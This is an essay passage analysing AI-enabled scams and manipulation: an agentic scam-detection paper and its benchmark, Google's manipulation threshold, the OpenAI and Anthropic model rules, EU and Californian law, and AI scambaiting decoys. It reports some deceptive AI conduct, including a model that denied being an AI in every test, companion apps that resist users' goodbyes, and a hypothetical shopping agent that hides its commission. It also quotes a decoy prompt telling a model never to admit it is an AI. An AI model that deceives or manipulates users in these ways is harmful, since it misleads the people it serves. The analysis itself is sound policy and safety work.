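Fraud is a more promising target for automatic detection than manipulation in general, because at some point the scammer has to ask for something. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, present a detector for the slow scams that filters reading one message at a time miss. It works like this:

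1. It checks each message from the other person for links, phone numbers and email addresses. If the sender also claims to represent a company, it checks whether the details belong to that company.
2. After three messages, a language model writes a short summary of the conversation, including who the sender claims to be and who they seem to be, and sets a threat level.
3. The model updates the summary every five messages if there is no apparent threat and every two if the threat is high.
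4. A second model reads the summary and the latest messages and decides whether the conversation is turning into a scam.
5. A third writes the user some plain advice.

The paper introduces a benchmark, ConScamBench-278, made up of 128 scams of eight kinds and 150 harmless conversations. ChatGPT wrote 18 of the scams, and the other 110 were real. The paper also uses LoveFraud02, a collection of 83 real romance scams with a median length of 469 messages. The table compares the full system with simpler detectors built on the same language model. Its counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

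| Detector | Benchmark scams caught (of 128) | False alarms (of 150) | Romance scams caught (of 83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 126 | 4 | 83 |
| One prompt containing the whole conversation | 124 | 2 | 81 |
| The last six messages only | 78 | 0 | 40 |
| Each message separately | 32 | 1 | about 6 |

Memory clearly matters, since the detector that judged each message separately missed nearly all the romance scams. The case for using a summary in particular is weaker, because putting the whole conversation in a single prompt worked about as well, with two more missed benchmark scams and two fewer false alarms. This method can't give a warning until the conversation is over, but software could repeat the prompt every few messages.

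The summary's main advantage is that it reduces the processing this repetition requires. Rereading a whole romance scam every three messages would take about 23 times as much text. In short conversations, though, the summary takes more processing than rereading everything. Adnan and colleagues also argue that long conversations won't fit into a model's memory, but their longest is about 58,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), which current models can handle.

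### False alarms and missing courtships

The four false alarms among 150 harmless conversations amount to a rate of 2.7%, but that figure combines two groups. The researchers took 135 of the conversations from public collections of ordinary dialogue and wrote the other 15 to resemble scams. They report that all four false alarms came from those 15, so the rate would be zero for ordinary dialogue and 27% for the scam-like conversations, although 15 is a very small sample.

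A further test used 76 harmless conversations that begin as a scam might, such as with a wrong number, a recruiter or a bank alert. The detector wrongly flagged five (6.6%). Adnan and colleagues call this a realistic upper limit for actual use, but that is hard to accept because the detector also wrongly flagged four of the first 15. Across both sets, it wrongly flagged nine of 91 conversations, or about 10%.

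Even a low rate produces many false alarms if scams are rare. If *p* is the share of conversations that are scams, *r* the share of scams the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of warnings that are correct is

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

In the benchmark, 98.4% of scams were detected and 2.7% of legitimate conversations were wrongly flagged. At those rates, if one conversation in 100 were a scam, only 27% of warnings would be correct. If the false-alarm rate were 6.6%, only 13% of warnings would be correct. A user who has already dismissed six wrong warnings may well dismiss a correct one too.

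The tests include no real courtships, the most important kind of harmless conversation to check. LoveFraud02 contains only scams, and none of the eight kinds of scam-like conversation in the extra test is a courtship. The system flagged half of the romance scams within six messages, long before any request for money. It may have recognised a scammer's script, which would be impressive, or it may flag any stranger who is affectionate online. Running it on genuine dating-app conversations, with the users' consent, would show which.

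One of the two scams it missed was a romance-baiting conversation that read like ordinary friendly talk and ended before anyone mentioned money. This could be a serious weakness if a gang switches accounts before asking for money.

People need some help telling scam conversations from harmless ones. Adnan and colleagues asked 100 people to judge 12 conversations without the detector. They identified scams 73.5% of the time but recognised harmless conversations only 49.5% of the time, counting "not sure" as a wrong answer. They also knew to look for scams, and real targets usually don't.

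Another 45 people used the detector and chose a safe action after 86.7% of its scam warnings. In the minority of cases where they rejected the warning, they still chose a safe action 66.7% of the time. There was no control group, and in the first study 83% of people had already picked the safe response to a risky situation. The questions differed between the studies, but the similar figures are a reason to doubt that the warnings caused much of the caution.

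Privacy could also limit the detector's use, since it has to read someone's romantic messages as they arrive. The researchers chose models that an organisation can run on its own computers, so the messages needn't go to an outside company. But the main model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone, so most people would have to trust someone else's server with their messages.

Nobody has yet shown that a detector like this saves people money, and the loss figures from Commonwealth Bank and TPG don't separate out the effect of any one tool. A phone company could test this by turning the warnings on for a random half of the customers who agree to take part and comparing the two groups' losses.

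### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

AI companies can also intervene before a model reaches the public. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now defines this threshold as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably lead to additional severe harm. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

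If a model reaches the threshold, Google's staff have to approve a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company releases the model. The safeguards might include further training, monitoring and checks on who is using the model. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of the model because it expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society can defend itself.

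Google DeepMind tests for this partly through the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, and it confirms that it tested Gemini 3 Pro this way (Google DeepMind, 2026). But those experiments involved a dollar bonus and an invented supplement, so the stakes were far below severe harm. The framework also doesn't specify how large a change in belief would count as "substantial", so outsiders can't use the published results to check whether a model has reached the threshold. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

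The threshold is also far too high to protect a shopper or a lonely user of a companion app. Google has a second, lower level for significant but not severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, but not from manipulation.

Under another clause, Google may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected when it decides whether a release is acceptable, since its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company did the same, the threshold could fall to the standard of the least careful one.

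### Rules written for the models themselves

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left the subject mainly to its usage policies and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the spec around five values, two of which, honesty and supporting human agency, bear directly on manipulation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

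The spec also has red lines, which no customer can change. According to the text reprinted on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the October revision left the red lines unchanged.

According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually want as a decision the user has already made. This standard goes further than most definitions of manipulation. It counts against covert steering even when the goal is good, as it was for the agents in Shen and colleagues' experiment that secretly encouraged people to rely on their friends.

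Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. This matters for sales agents, because the cases they commonly face are the hard ones. It is clear that a shop's assistant may recommend the shop's own products and must not invent a discount, but much less clear how sympathetic it may be to a customer who has just mentioned a divorce.

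The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a test close to Strudler's: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch the insurance agent whose condolences are meant to raise sales, but it relies on the model to notice what it is doing.

A written rule is only evidence of what a company wants. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models followed developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's, but both models are now old, and the two scores aren't comparable because the rules differ. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet denied being an AI in every one of Gressel and colleagues' tests, so a model can have a good average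 and still fail completely on a single rule.

### A hidden commission under Article 5

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". Process harm alone is therefore not enough. The main ban on manipulation has four conditions:

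- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, to that person, someone else or a group.

Suppose a man asks a shopping agent to find a washing machine for a small flat. A €450 model would suit him, but the agent earns a commission on a €600 one. The agent tells him that it compares products impartially, sympathises about his noisy old machine and recommends the €600 model, which he buys.

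The claim to be impartial is deceptive, so the first condition is probably met. That condition would be harder to prove if the agent had made no such claim and had only listed the more expensive machine first. The second condition is probably met too, because most shoppers would want to know about the commission before relying on the advice.

He might have bought the €600 machine anyway, so the third condition is difficult to prove for one customer. A regulator could test it across many customers by having the company disclose the commission to a random half of them. If far fewer people in that half chose the more expensive machine than in the other half, secrecy was changing decisions.

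The case probably fails on the fourth condition, significant harm. The man has lost €150 at most, and the Act's introductory text describes significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on someone's health or financial interests. If a million customers each lost €150, the total would be €150 million. The Act mentions harm to groups, but it is unclear whether that covers many small losses to unconnected people. The introductory text also protects ordinary advertising that complies with other laws.

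The answer could change if the man mentions that he is behind on his rent and the agent steers him into an expensive loan, which could do him serious financial harm. Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and this ban might also apply.

### Consumer law asks for less harm

The hidden commission is more likely to break ordinary consumer law. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading omissions, including hiding a message's commercial purpose, if they are likely to lead an average consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't. It doesn't require significant harm. In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive practices, including omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice.

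US regulators already act against manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. But that case concerned screens investigators could look at. An agent may say something different to every customer, so a regulator investigating one would need the company's instructions to the agent and a large sample of its conversations.

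OpenAI's own rules would also cover the case. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, which discusses an earlier version of the spec, explains that developers may give a model a specialised role but may not have it pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. A developer who breaks OpenAI's policies can lose access to its models. OpenAI could enforce its rules faster than a court could, if it found out about the violation.

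### Laws that require disclosure

Article 50 of the AI Act also requires providers to design conversational systems so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, the duty applies from 2 August 2026. Users must be told by the first interaction, which rules out the late disclosure that lost Luo and colleagues' chatbot fewer sales than disclosure at the start. But the washing-machine agent could comply by calling itself an AI assistant without mentioning its commission.

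California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It applies only to bots used to sell something or influence a vote, and it forbids misleading someone about whether they are talking to a bot in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation. A company can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it is using a bot. The law may not have covered Jessie, because it is debatable whether a donation counts as a commercial transaction.

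California's companion-chatbot law took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Operators need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue.

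As passed, the law doesn't forbid the clingy responses to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Users of these apps already know that the character is artificial, so another reminder is unlikely to make "You're leaving already?" less persuasive. A rule requiring the app to end the conversation when the user says goodbye would address the problem more directly, and an auditor could check compliance with a script.

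### Letting decoys lie to scammers

An AI decoy that keeps a scammer talking does almost everything these rules forbid. It hides that it is an AI, invents a life story and pursues a secret goal. Banning those techniques would end AI scambaiting, but an exception for developers with a good purpose would be open to anyone who claimed to have one.

Existing laws partly avoid this problem because their scope depends on the purpose of the deception and the harm it does. California's bot law doesn't apply to a decoy that sells nothing and seeks no votes. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is unlikely to apply either, since it requires significant harm and wasting a scammer's time hardly qualifies, although that is less certain if the person typing is a trafficked worker who will be punished for failing. Article 50 exempts systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime. This exemption suits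 police decoys, but a bank or a start-up may not have such authorisation. European lawmakers could resolve this by licensing private operators.

An operator should be allowed to hide an agent's identity and goal only from someone it has specific grounds to suspect of fraud. It should use what it learns only to stop fraud, and it should end the conversation if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. A call to a number that belongs to nobody is not enough evidence by itself, because honest people misdial, but the first minute of the conversation may provide enough.

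Model makers can't enforce this by reading prompts. "You are a lonely widower, never admit to being an AI" could come from a bank's decoy or from a romance scammer, and the scammer can add that the purpose is to catch criminals. Refusing both blocks legitimate decoys too, and ChatterBox reports that several models wouldn't play a convincing victim. A better solution is for model makers to give the capability only to operators whose identity and purpose they have checked, and to review samples of those operators' conversations. Google already lists user verification among its possible safeguards.

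An operator with that permission would still have to be honest with its own customers. A bank's agent can pose as a confused elderly customer to a scammer who is after his savings, but when it phones the customer himself about a blocked payment, it should tell him that it is an AI and that it works for the bank.
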